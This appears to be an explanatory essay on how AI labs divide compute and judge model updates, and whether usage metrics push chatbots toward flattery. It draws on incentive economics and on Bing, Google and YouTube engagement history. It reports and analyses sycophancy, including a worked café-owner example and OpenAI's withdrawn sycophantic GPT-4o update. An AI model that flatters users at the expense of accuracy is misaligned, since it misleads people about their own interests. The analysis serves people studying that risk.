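# How allocating compute to research teams by usage metrics shapes model character

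## How AI companies divide computing power and judge their models

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. Large AI companies have less of it than their teams ask for, so they have to decide which projects go ahead and which wait. They also have to decide whether a new version of a model is good enough to replace the old one, and for this they increasingly look at usage, meaning how many people use the product, how often they return and what they pay. Usage can depend on a chatbot's manner as well as its abilities. If people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, and teams behind popular products get more chips, then this way of allocating compute could change how candid models are with their users.

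### What compute pays for

Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* describes compute as the processing power, networking and storage used to train and serve AI models, most of it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Companies use some of it for training runs, the long computations that turn data into a model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the Astra model, released in September 2026, came out of the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Companies also use compute for experiments, smaller runs in which researchers test an idea before committing a full training run to it. Training and experiments together make up a company's research compute. The rest goes to answering users, which engineers call inference. Each reply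 takes a little chip time, so a product with hundreds of millions of users needs a great deal of it.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an episode of the Core Memory podcast, that the company uses more compute for exploratory research than for training the finished model.

Research competes with serving users because both run on largely the same chips. In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them (Fortune, 2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* covered a video in which Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research. Axios noted that limited compute at companies like Anthropic can also make the service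 worse for customers.

Buying more chips has not ended the shortage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, when the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Demand inside the company has also grown, as its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day and, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), are running more experiments.

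Usage affects how much compute a company has in total, which is separate from its effect on how the company divides that compute among teams. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 55 cents for every dollar of its $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Money on that scale has to come from customers or from investors who watch customer demand. So a popular product can bring researchers more chips even if the company doesn't tie each research team's share to usage.

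### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI executive Greg Brockman has said that the company divides its compute at three levels. Senior leaders split it between research and products, the heads of research divide the research share, and a small team moves chips between projects.

Chen decides how to divide the compute set aside for research. In the Core Memory interview, he said that he and Jakub Pachocki, who shapes the company's research direction with him, review a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, trying to understand each one and rank them. The research staff numbered about 500 at the time, and Chen treated compute allocation as one way to tell them the priorities. He said the hardest decisions involve projects the company cannot fund for now. He also admitted that people get very creative with backroom deals for GPUs.

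By June 2026 the process had become somewhat more directive. Chen told the Latent Space podcast, in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), that he gives large blocks of compute to perhaps three to five bets from each research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools, which they can spend on work they believe in or use to adjust the allocations from above. The organisations he listed cover pre-training (the first large pass over data, which gives a model its general knowledge), reinforcement learning (training by trial and score, which he described as teaching models to reason), and alignment and post-training. Post-training includes everything after the first pass and shapes most of a model's manner with people. Post-training teams therefore draw on the same research budget as the teams that make models more knowledgeable or better at mathematics.

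In explaining how he allocates research compute, Chen cites the core roadmap and the kinds of results that advance the research programme. He does not give usage as a reason, and he told Core Memory that getting too lost in driving up the bottom line is a trap. This is an executive's description of his own process, and it covers only the research share. The split between research and products is a separate decision, which user demand directly affects. Products can also lose compute. Brockman told Stratechery that the compute shortage forces OpenAI to prune, and he gave the example of Sora, a video generator that the company cancelled because it could not put entertainment ahead of other work.

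No published account shows an AI company dividing research compute by a usage formula. Claims that metrics steer research budgets are based on reports of pressure inside companies or on inferences from the companies' later actions.

### What the usage metrics count

A usage metric measures how much people use a product or pay for it. Each common metric leaves something out. The table also includes user signals, which measure opinion more than use, because companies often consider them alongside usage metrics.

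| Metric | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly active users | Different people who use the product at least once in a day or a week | How much each person uses it, and whether it helped |
| Retention | The share of a group of users who come back after a set time, such as 30 days | Their reason for coming back; a person whose one problem the model solved for good counts as a loss |
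| Time spent | Minutes of use | Whether a long session means interest or repeated failure |
| Tokens | The words and word fragments that a model reads and writes | Whether the text was worth having; a wordier model scores higher |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Who uses the product, and whether the payments will last |
| User signals | Thumbs up or down, and choices between two replies | The people who never vote, and consequences that appear after the vote |

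Analysts often combine daily and weekly user counts to gauge how regularly people use a product, which neither count shows alone. If a product has 100 million daily and 400 million weekly users, the average weekly user uses it on 1.75 days out of seven (100 million times seven, divided by 400 million).

User counts leave out enough to matter when a company is choosing between products. At a summit held by the newsletter Big Technology, Brockman put ChatGPT at about a billion users and AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, at 10 or 20 million. A company that went by user counts would treat agents as a sideline, but in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he cites the small number to show how early compute has become a constraint. User counts can also stay flat while a model improves. Brockman conceded to Stratechery that people who use chat in place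 of a search engine may get little direct benefit from a more intelligent model.

Revenue shows that a customer thought a model was worth paying for, but the customer is often not the user. Businesses supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* pointed out that outsiders don't know how many people are using the model or whether the revenue will last. Customers may also pay for some time before learning whether a product was worth it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which found that the value of their AI investments had not arrived.

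All of these are proxy metrics, which stand in for a goal that is hard to measure, here whether the product benefits its users. A company can also set a guardrail metric, which must not get worse even if the main metric improves. For instance, a team might be allowed to raise retention only if the rate of factual errors does not increase. Guardrail metrics do not protect qualities that the company does not measure.

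### What model character means

Model character is a model's stable tendencies in dealing with people, such as how warm, candid, cautious, persistent or flattering it is. For example, character would affect how a chatbot responds to a man who says he has quit his job to open a café and asks what it thinks of the plan. He has enough savings for eight months and has never worked in catering.

One model might reply that this took real courage, that his passion will carry him through the difficult months, and that he should trust his instincts. Another might briefly wish him well, then point out that eight months leaves very little room for a slow start, ask what rent he has agreed to pay, and suggest working in someone else's café for a few weeks before he signs a lease.

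The two replies differ in character. Both are polite, neither contains a plain factual error or breaks a safety rule, and a mathematics or coding test would not distinguish the models that wrote them. The flattering reply is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. The candid reply could be much warmer without becoming sycophantic or less useful. It is hard to guess which reply would earn the thumbs up. The man might prefer the flattering one that evening and the candid one a year later, but his rating would reflect only his preference that evening.

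### The steps of a chatbot update

When a user notices that a chatbot has become chattier or more deferential, the cause is usually an update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produced these updates in the spring of 2025. By that point, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in about a year. All five focused on personality and helpfulness.

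OpenAI begins an update by testing many candidate changes to the training process separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. Post-training starts from a pre-trained model. Staff first train it on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt and the training system scores them, adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

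The scores come from several reward signals at once. Some concern correctness, helpfulness or safety, some concern agreement with the Model Spec (OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave), and some concern whether users like the answer. OpenAI stresses that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour that comes out at the end. In the simplest version the total reward is a weighted sum,

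R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that the company gives it.

The café owner example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the main signal scores the candid reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5, so training on that signal alone favours candour. Now add a signal based on thumbs up, with weight w, that scores the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The totals are 0.7 + 0.5w for the candid reply and 0.5 + 0.9w for the flattering one, so the flattering reply scores higher when w is greater than 0.5. The numbers are made up, but weighted sums in general allow this kind of reversal, so a company can change which reply training favours by adding a signal, even if it leaves the main one untouched.

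The finished candidate then goes through checks before launch. In offline evaluations, it answers fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also spend time talking to it, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that the automated tests might miss. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at that time they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. The last check is an A/B test, a randomised trial that gives different versions to different users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and "usage patterns", a term it did not define and that may or may not include retention. Managers then used all these results to decide whether to launch. After the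 spring of 2025, OpenAI committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looked good.

### Three places where a usage metric can enter

An AI company can apply a usage metric as a budget rule, to decide which teams get compute; as a training signal, to decide what to reward the model for; or as a launch test, to decide which version to release. People who argue about whether engagement is corrupting chatbots often mix up these uses, which affect different things and at different speeds.

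A rule for dividing compute among teams determines which projects exist and how many experiments they can run. It affects a model's character only through what those teams then choose to build. A coding team might win extra chips because its product is popular and spend them all on training that rewards code for passing tests, with no effect on flattery. Research heads could also divide compute purely on scientific judgement while the post-training team rewards the model for getting a thumbs up from users.

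A metric probably changes a model's character most when it is used as a training signal, because training applies it repeatedly to single replies. Retention is much harder to use this way than a thumbs up, which rates one reply and arrives within seconds. Retention is measured per person, weeks later and after dozens of conversations, so it is difficult to turn into a score for any one reply. Proof that a company watches retention closely is therefore weak evidence that it trains on retention.

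A launch test can only choose among the candidates that training has already produced, which limits how much it can change a model. Suppose flattery is normally distributed across candidates and the most flattering one always wins the A/B test. With two candidates, the winner's flattery will be about 0.56 standard deviations above the candidate average, on average, and with ten, about 1.5. These increases can accumulate if each winner becomes the starting point for the next update. The test can also influence training, since a team that knows which traits win has a reason to train for them.

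Usage metrics could serve as a training signal, a launch test or a budget rule, and each would require different evidence. For a training signal, it would be the list of reward signals and their weights, or an experiment that trains two otherwise identical models with and without the signal. For a launch test, it would be a decision in which a usage result outweighed an objection. For a budget rule, it would be allocation records in which a team's compute rose and fell with its usage figures, though even a clear pattern would not establish whether the favoured teams had built models of a different character. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days as too sycophantic, is relevant to the first two because its training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and a favourable A/B test preceded its launch, but it is not evidence of which teams got chips.

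## What economic theory predicts when budgets follow a metric

Economists have studied organisations that reward the work they can measure, such as schools, fast-food chains and conglomerates, and their results suggest what would happen if an AI company allocated compute to its teams by usage. In several of these results, customers end up worse off than if the company had ignored the metric, even though the metric was reasonable and teams responded to it honestly. Economists have also found good reasons to use metrics, chiefly that teams can lobby a manager who relies on judgement instead.

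### Jobs with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills covered by standardised tests. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects how employees divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Better tests of basic skills would not resolve the dispute, because the problem comes from the skills that nobody can test.

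Suppose the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus then reduces to

a = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more work on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more work on the unmeasured one, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 4, well under half of what the measured work is worth. If k is 0.9, the formula gives −0.8, so any bonus does more harm than good. But k can also be negative, if work on one task makes the other easier, and then the employer should pay a bonus above 10.

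Holmstrom and Milgrom's second example is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can see whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job would be worthless without that kind of care, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed. The proof assumes that people enjoy working up to a point. Under a flat fee, the contractor does that much work and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. If only speed earns a bonus, he loses money for every hour he spends on care, so he puts all his hours into speed.

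An AI company that gave compute to whichever teams raised retention would be in the homeowner's position. A post-training team can use its training runs to make the model warmer, which might raise retention within weeks, or to make it more accurate, which users might not notice for months. The reward is compute instead of pay, but researchers need compute to do their work, so the prospect of getting more could motivate them in much the same way.

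Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to profit or sales. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has reason to protect it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let it decline. This evidence fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations, and it concerns pay rather than compute budgets. A research team is more like the salaried manager than the franchisee. It would receive chips based on this quarter's retention, and if users stopped trusting the product two years later, the harm would fall on the whole company.

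Employers can also avoid the problem by splitting the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom calculated that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the remaining tasks to the other, then offer strong incentives only to the first. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, showed that it is sometimes better for several people to share the poorly measured tasks. Separate retention and accuracy teams at an AI company would stop researchers from neglecting accuracy to chase retention, but the split would not help if both teams had to compete for chips on their retention figures.

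### When the metric and the goal have different weights

The economist George Baker studied a related problem in papers from 1992 and 2002. In his setting, the metric may respond to everything the employee does, but it weights the parts of the job differently than the employer would. Baker pictured the two sets of weights as arrows and measured the metric's distortion by the angle between them.

As an example, take a team with 100 training runs. It spends x of them on warmth and 100 − x on accuracy. Usage (U) and the benefit to users (V) both depend on the split:

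U = 3√x + √(100 − x)

V = √x + 3√(100 − x)

With these illustrative weights, warmth counts three times as much as accuracy toward usage but only a third as much toward benefit. The square roots make returns diminish, so the first 25 runs on either quality add as much as the next 75.

| Runs on warmth | Runs on accuracy | Usage (U) | Benefit (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
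| 10 | 90 | 19.0 | 31.6 |

A team that maximises usage spends 90 runs on warmth and produces a benefit of 19.0. A team that maximises benefit spends 10 and produces 31.6. The ratio of 19.0 to 31.6 is 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3):

(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6.

The angle is about 53 degrees. With a fixed number of runs and square-root returns, the same rule holds for any pair of weights. Maximising usage would not make users any worse off if the arrows pointed the same way, but it would give them no benefit if the arrows were at right angles.

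An even split gives users 28.3, or 89% of the maximum. In this example, the company would do better to ignore its usage data and split the budget evenly than to maximise usage.

In the usual contract version of the problem, employees also choose how hard to work, and the employer can respond to a poor metric by tying less pay to it. With the same two sets of weights, and assuming that effort has a quadratic cost and nobody minds risk, the best bonus is 60% of what it would be with a perfect metric. That bonus produces only 36% (the square of the cosine) of the value that a perfect metric would allow. An employer who can't fix a distorted metric should therefore weaken the incentive attached to it.

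The training-run example also illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Imagine that the team has always split its runs evenly and that its budget has grown from 50 runs to 100. Usage and benefit have both risen from 20 to 28.3, so an analyst looking at the history would conclude that usage is an excellent proxy for benefit. The company then tells the team to maximise usage. Usage rises to 31.6, but benefit drops to 19.0, less than when the team had half as many runs. Usage tracked benefit in the past data because the team was not yet trading accuracy for warmth.

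*The Perverse and the Reverse* (2005), a Gresham College lecture on measurement, opened with a joke about its own attendance. The speaker said that attendance was one of the organisers' key measures of success, so with so many people in the room they had perhaps already succeeded, however good or bad the lecture turned out to be.

### How a budget rule compounds

In the training-run example, the team's total budget stays fixed. A rule for dividing compute among teams can have a larger effect, because each team's results in one quarter determine what it can attempt in the next.

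Suppose two teams each start with half of the research budget. One works on warmth and raises the return rate by 2 percentage points a quarter. The other works on accuracy and raises it by 0.2 points, since users seldom notice when the model avoids an error. The company sets each team's next share in proportion to its current share multiplied by its measured gain. After one quarter, that product is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the warmth team and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the accuracy team, so the warmth team gets 1/1.1, or 91%, of the budget. The ratio of their shares grows tenfold each quarter, so after two quarters it is 100:1 and the warmth team holds 99%.

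This assumes that each team's gain stays the same whatever its budget and that managers apply the rule without exceptions. If they always reserve half of the budget to split evenly and apply the rule only to the other half, the warmth team gets 70% after one quarter and settles near 73%.

The speed depends on how much the measured gains differ. With a 10% advantage instead of a tenfold one, the warmth team would need about six years to reach 91%. The timing of the gains also matters. If the accuracy team's work would have raised the return rate by 10 points after a year, as people came to rely on the product, a quarterly rule would have taken almost all of the team's chips before the gain appeared. A rule that waited a full year might have favoured accuracy.

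### Choosing versions as a form of optimisation

A company that always releases the version with the highest return rate, and builds the next versions from it, is selectively breeding its models, even if it never trains on its A/B results. A farmer who keeps only the hens that lay the most eggs will, over generations, also change any trait that tends to go with laying, even without knowing any genetics. The process also resembles a very simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a reply that scores 1 changes the model and a reply that scores 0 does not.

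Even a fairly weak link between flattery and usage can produce the effect. If the return rates of five versions follow a normal distribution, the best will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with return rate, the winner's flattery will be about 0.35 standard deviations above that of the average version (0.3 × 1.16). At that correlation, differences in flattery account for only 9% of the variation in return rates.

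If the new versions in each round vary as much as the old ones did, the shift will be about 1.7 standard deviations after five rounds and 3.5 after ten. Testing more versions in each round makes less difference, since going from five versions to a hundred only raises the shift from about 0.35 to 0.75 standard deviations a round. A company that updates its model often therefore has more to worry about than one that tests many versions at once.

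This kind of selection increases every trait that correlates with a high return rate, including good ones. If accuracy also had a correlation of 0.3 with return rate, it would increase as quickly as flattery, and users might well be better off overall.

A/B testing also optimises a model more weakly than training, which scores replies one at a time. A decision to launch or withhold one version conveys at most one bit of information, and a choice among five conveys at most 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). A handful of A/B tests alone would be unlikely to turn a candid model into a flatterer. They could more easily preserve and build on flattery introduced in training.

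### What happens when headquarters decides

Without a formula, a company would have to rely on somebody's judgement, which has its own problems. Economists have studied those problems in the internal capital markets of conglomerates, where headquarters collects money from the divisions and decides which ones may invest it. An AI company that divides a fixed stock of chips among its teams does something similar.

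Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, explained why central control can help. A bank can refuse to lend to a project, but only headquarters can take money from one of the company's projects and give it to another, which Stein called "winner-picking". This can create value even when the company can't raise any more money in total, so the argument suits a company that is short of chips. It also holds for self-interested executives, since a chief executive who cares only about the size of her empire would still prefer a more valuable empire to a less valuable one of the same size.

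There is evidence that this happens. *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* found that when one plant needed more resources, headquarters took capital and workers from the company's other plants, especially the less productive ones, and productivity across the company rose. Stein's analysis implies that headquarters may pick winners better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects. OpenAI's research heads were ranking about 300 projects in 2025, which could make this difficult, although those projects had more in common than the divisions of a typical conglomerate.

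*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) offers an explanation for why companies often subsidize their weak divisions. In their theory, a division manager can spend time running his division or improving his prospects elsewhere, for example by accepting speaking engagements that do nothing for the company. The manager of a weak division loses less by neglecting it, so he does more of this, and the chief executive then has to offer him more to stay. A cash raise would come out of money that she could otherwise spend as she liked, whereas most of the cost of giving his division extra capital falls on the shareholders. She therefore gives his division the capital, which leaves less for the strong division.

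The distortion is worst when one division is weak and the other is strong, because the strong division's manager has so much already that he won't leave over a smaller budget. If both divisions are weak, taking capital from one manager to please the other makes the first unhappy, so the chief executive pays them both in cash and invests efficiently. An AI company could use compute to retain staff, as the chief executive uses capital in the first case. A research lead with an offer from a rival might stay in return for a larger block of chips, whether or not his project was the best use for them.

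Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, reached a similar result through a different argument. In their theory, each division can make an investment that helps the whole company or one that mainly helps itself. NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of an earlier version of the work, uses Gucci's handbags and perfume as an example. The two lines share a brand, and either could raise its own profits by cutting quality, which would hurt the other. Headquarters can get the divisions to cooperate only by moving money from the one with better opportunities to the one with worse, and it has to move more as the divisions become less alike.

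The researchers tested this on US companies between 1979 and 1993. Diversified companies were worth 9.6% less on average than a comparison with specialised companies would suggest, and those whose divisions had more varied opportunities were worth less. But some diversified companies traded at a premium, and Scharfstein and Stein noted that later work had challenged part of the evidence for a discount.

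A model's reputation for candour can be an asset that several teams share. If a company's chat, search and coding products all run on one model, the chat team could raise its own retention by making the model more flattering, but the other teams would lose some of their users' trust. The chat team's usage figures would not include that loss.

In both of these theories, executives with discretion give too much to weak divisions. A usage formula leads to the opposite mistake when it keeps raising the budget of whichever team has the best figures. A company that moved from discretion to a formula might therefore correct the first error for a while before making the second.

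Reallocation weakens managers' incentives even when headquarters chooses well. Brusco and Panunzi, in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, pointed out that managers who value the funds under their control have less reason to generate them if headquarters will move the proceeds elsewhere. A product team that raised revenue and then saw the extra chips go to mathematics research might try less hard next time. Letting teams keep some of the compute their products pay for would reduce this problem, which is one argument for tying budgets to usage.

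### Lobbying and the case for usage metrics

*Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) uses the term influence costs for what an organisation loses when its members try to sway decisions for their own benefit. They include the effort people put into lobbying, the poor decisions that follow when it succeeds, and the organisation's attempts to limit it. Milgrom and Roberts thought that any central authority would face these costs, because "the authority to intervene inevitably implies the authority to intervene inefficiently." The backroom deals for GPUs that Mark Chen described at OpenAI are a plausible example, though he did not say how much time they took or whether they led to worse decisions.

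Lobbying is hard to prevent because the people who know most about a project usually want it to continue. In an earlier essay, Milgrom and Roberts listed three remedies. An organisation can limit access to the decision makers, change its decision criteria to favour people who do productive work, or pay its members to spend their time well. They concluded that an efficient organisation would use pay only as a last resort.

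Adopting a usage metric changes the criteria for allocating compute, and it also brings in outside information from users, who don't care which research team gets the chips. A persuasive research lead can make a weak project sound promising in a meeting, but she can't raise its retention figure by arguing for it.

Even a crude rule can save a lot of haggling. Milgrom and Roberts described how De Beers, which supplied more than 80% of the world's diamonds in 1980, sold its uncut stones. Customers told De Beers what they wanted, and it made up a box for each of them at a non-negotiable price. Buyers who refused a box could expect not to be invited back. Some buyers presumably got stones that would have suited others better, but nobody spent weeks valuing and arguing over each stone. A fixed formula for allocating GPUs could save researchers' time in the same way.

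Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued for limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect employees but matter little to the organisation. Allocating offices or parking spaces would fit that description. The division of compute matters a great deal to both the researchers and the company, so Milgrom's argument only partly supports a fixed rule.

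The other main argument for usage metrics is that they carry information about value. People who keep getting wrong answers from a chatbot have a reason to switch to another. A research group that ignored usage could spend years improving something that nobody needed. In the training-run example, usage was a harmful target because its weights were so far from those of user benefit. Suppose the usage weights were 2 for warmth and 3 for accuracy, with benefit still weighted 1 and 3. Maximising usage would then give users 96% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 89% for an even split. In this example, maximising usage beats an even split whenever the angle between the two sets of weights is less than about 27 degrees. People who disagree about whether to use the metric may therefore be disagreeing about the size of that angle.

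Lobbying would probably continue under a usage rule. Teams could argue about who counts as an active user, how long to wait before measuring a gain, and which team deserves credit for it. A rule whose effects compound could even increase lobbying. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) concluded in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in organisations with several units. An accuracy team whose share had dropped from 50% to 9% in one quarter would have a strong reason to lobby.

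### Where the predictions could fail

The multitask prediction depends on warmth and accuracy competing for the same runs. If better training data made replies both warmer and more accurate, k in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula would be negative, and rewarding usage would help accuracy too. The prediction would also fail if researchers cared enough about accuracy to give up chips for it. A company could encourage this by hiring people who care about the qualities it can't measure, and it could then use stronger incentives on the ones it can. An experiment that trained a model on user approval and found no loss of accuracy would count against the prediction, at least for that training method.

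Diminishing returns could slow the compounding, though perhaps by less than one might expect. If each team's total gain grew with the square root of its budget, a team with a tenfold advantage would still end up with 99% of the compute. A team with a twofold advantage would stop at 80%, whereas with constant returns it would eventually get almost all the compute. The process would end sooner if the warmth team ran out of ideas and its quarterly gain fell to that of the accuracy team. It would never start if research leaders ranked projects by scientific promise and ignored past usage gains, which is closer to how Chen describes his own decisions.

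A shift of 1.7 standard deviations in flattery matters little if users can barely tell the most flattering version from the least. Noise also weakens selection, and if half of the variation in measured return rates were due to chance, the shift per round would fall from 0.35 to 0.25 standard deviations. A guardrail metric for flattery could stop the drift if it detected the kind of flattery that was increasing. If people tired of flattery and returned more often to candid models, flattery would correlate negatively with return rates, and A/B tests would make models more candid.

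Usage metrics would not reduce lobbying if teams could negotiate the metric's definition every quarter, because they would spend their time lobbying over that instead.

Scharfstein and Stein acknowledged that their result could reverse if managers of strong divisions had much better outside offers than managers of weak ones. That may be the normal situation in AI, where rival companies have the most reason to recruit from the teams behind the most successful products. Executives with discretion over compute might then give those teams extra to keep them from leaving, favouring popular products for much the same reason as a usage formula would.

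## What engagement targets did to online products and social platforms

Search engines, video sites and social networks gave their teams usage targets long before chatbots had a mass audience. Company experiments, leaked documents and outside audits now show fairly well what some of those targets did. In several cases a metric rose because the product had become worse, which goes beyond the neglect of unmeasured work that multitask theory predicts. In others the company noticed the problem and changed the metric, sometimes accepting a visible loss.

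### When a worse product scores higher

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user went up by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked more relevant beside such bad results.

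Bing's executives had made query share (Bing's share of all searches) and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, and many projects had incentives to raise them. A team that took the experiment's results at face value would have released the bug to everyone. It might have been tempted to, since Kohavi and colleagues reported that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. Kohavi and colleagues compared the gains to those of a shop that raises its prices and makes more money for a while, then loses its customers to competitors.

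To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

Bing made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to approve changes, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test can't measure the number of users, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a low number can mean that people found the answer quickly or gave up.

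Suppose an average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. A fault raises queries per session to 2.4 and cuts sessions to 9.5. The total rises 14% to 22.8, although users are returning less often. This would have counted as progress under Bing's old goal but not under its new measure.

The Bing experiment shows that the target would have rewarded degrading the results. Nobody at Bing did so on purpose, so it is not an example of a team corrupted by its target.

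A metric can also mislead because users take months to react. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people responded to changes in the ads on Google's search pages. In an ordinary A/B test, the immediate effect of extra ads hides any slower change in users' behavior. The researchers therefore showed one group the altered ads for a long period, typically about three months, and then showed that group and a control group identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned during the long period. To track the change as it happened, the researchers also compared the long-exposed group each day with a new random sample that saw the altered ads only that day.

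People who had seen poor ads became less willing to click on any ad, and people who had seen good ones became more willing. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, traced this to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Because of this effect, a change that increases clicks in a short test can reduce them in the long run. If extra ads raised clicks by 8% at first, but users' willingness to click later fell by 10%, Google would end up with about 3% fewer clicks than it started with (1.08 × 0.9 = 0.972).

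Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing its ad auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues reported that this was good for both users and the business. They worked in Google's search ads group, but the result was hardly convenient for people who sell ads. It also depended on the fact that annoyed users happened to cost Google money, so a longer test would not have detected a harm that fell on someone other than Google.

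### YouTube's move from clicks to hours

YouTube made a mistake much like Bing's, except that its engineers had trained a system to repeat it. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team valued views above all else when Cristos Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011. Engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. Then the team noticed that people were hopping quickly from one video to the next. Someone who searched for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it, but the click still counted as a success.

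On 15 March 2012, YouTube began recommending videos by watch time. Daily views fell by about 20%. Goodrow said he alternated between pride and panic until he saw from the data that just as many people were visiting and were watching for longer. Some video makers phoned to complain, including one who had quit his job to make misleading videos and now couldn't pay his mortgage.

YouTube told video makers that year that longer viewing suggested people were happier with what they had found, and that it would also bring in more revenue. Given the evidence YouTube had, watch time was a better measure than clicks. The company had also accepted a large drop in its best-known number to fix a fault, so managers don't always feel bound by a usage metric they chose.

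Watch time soon became a target. The Information reported that in the autumn of 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. That was about 20% of the time people spend watching television. YouTube had put its viewing at over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so viewing had to grow more than sevenfold in four years. Managers told employees that the goal mattered more than any other metric, including revenue, and would guide every major decision. YouTube reached it in October 2016. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow celebrated the milestone and called viewing time a better indication than views of whether people really enjoyed a video.

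YouTube employees noticed that outrage held people's attention, and some engineers called the problem "bad virality". *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation published in the Daily Herald, drew on conversations with more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, suggested before he left in 2016 that videos close to breaking the rules should stay on the site but not be recommended. YouTube rejected the idea, but adopted a version of it in January 2019.

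### How the target reached the teams

At a conference in 2017, someone asked Paul Covington, a Google engineer who helped design the recommendation system, how engineers chose its objective. He replied that this was a product decision and that engineers increased the metric they were given: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric".

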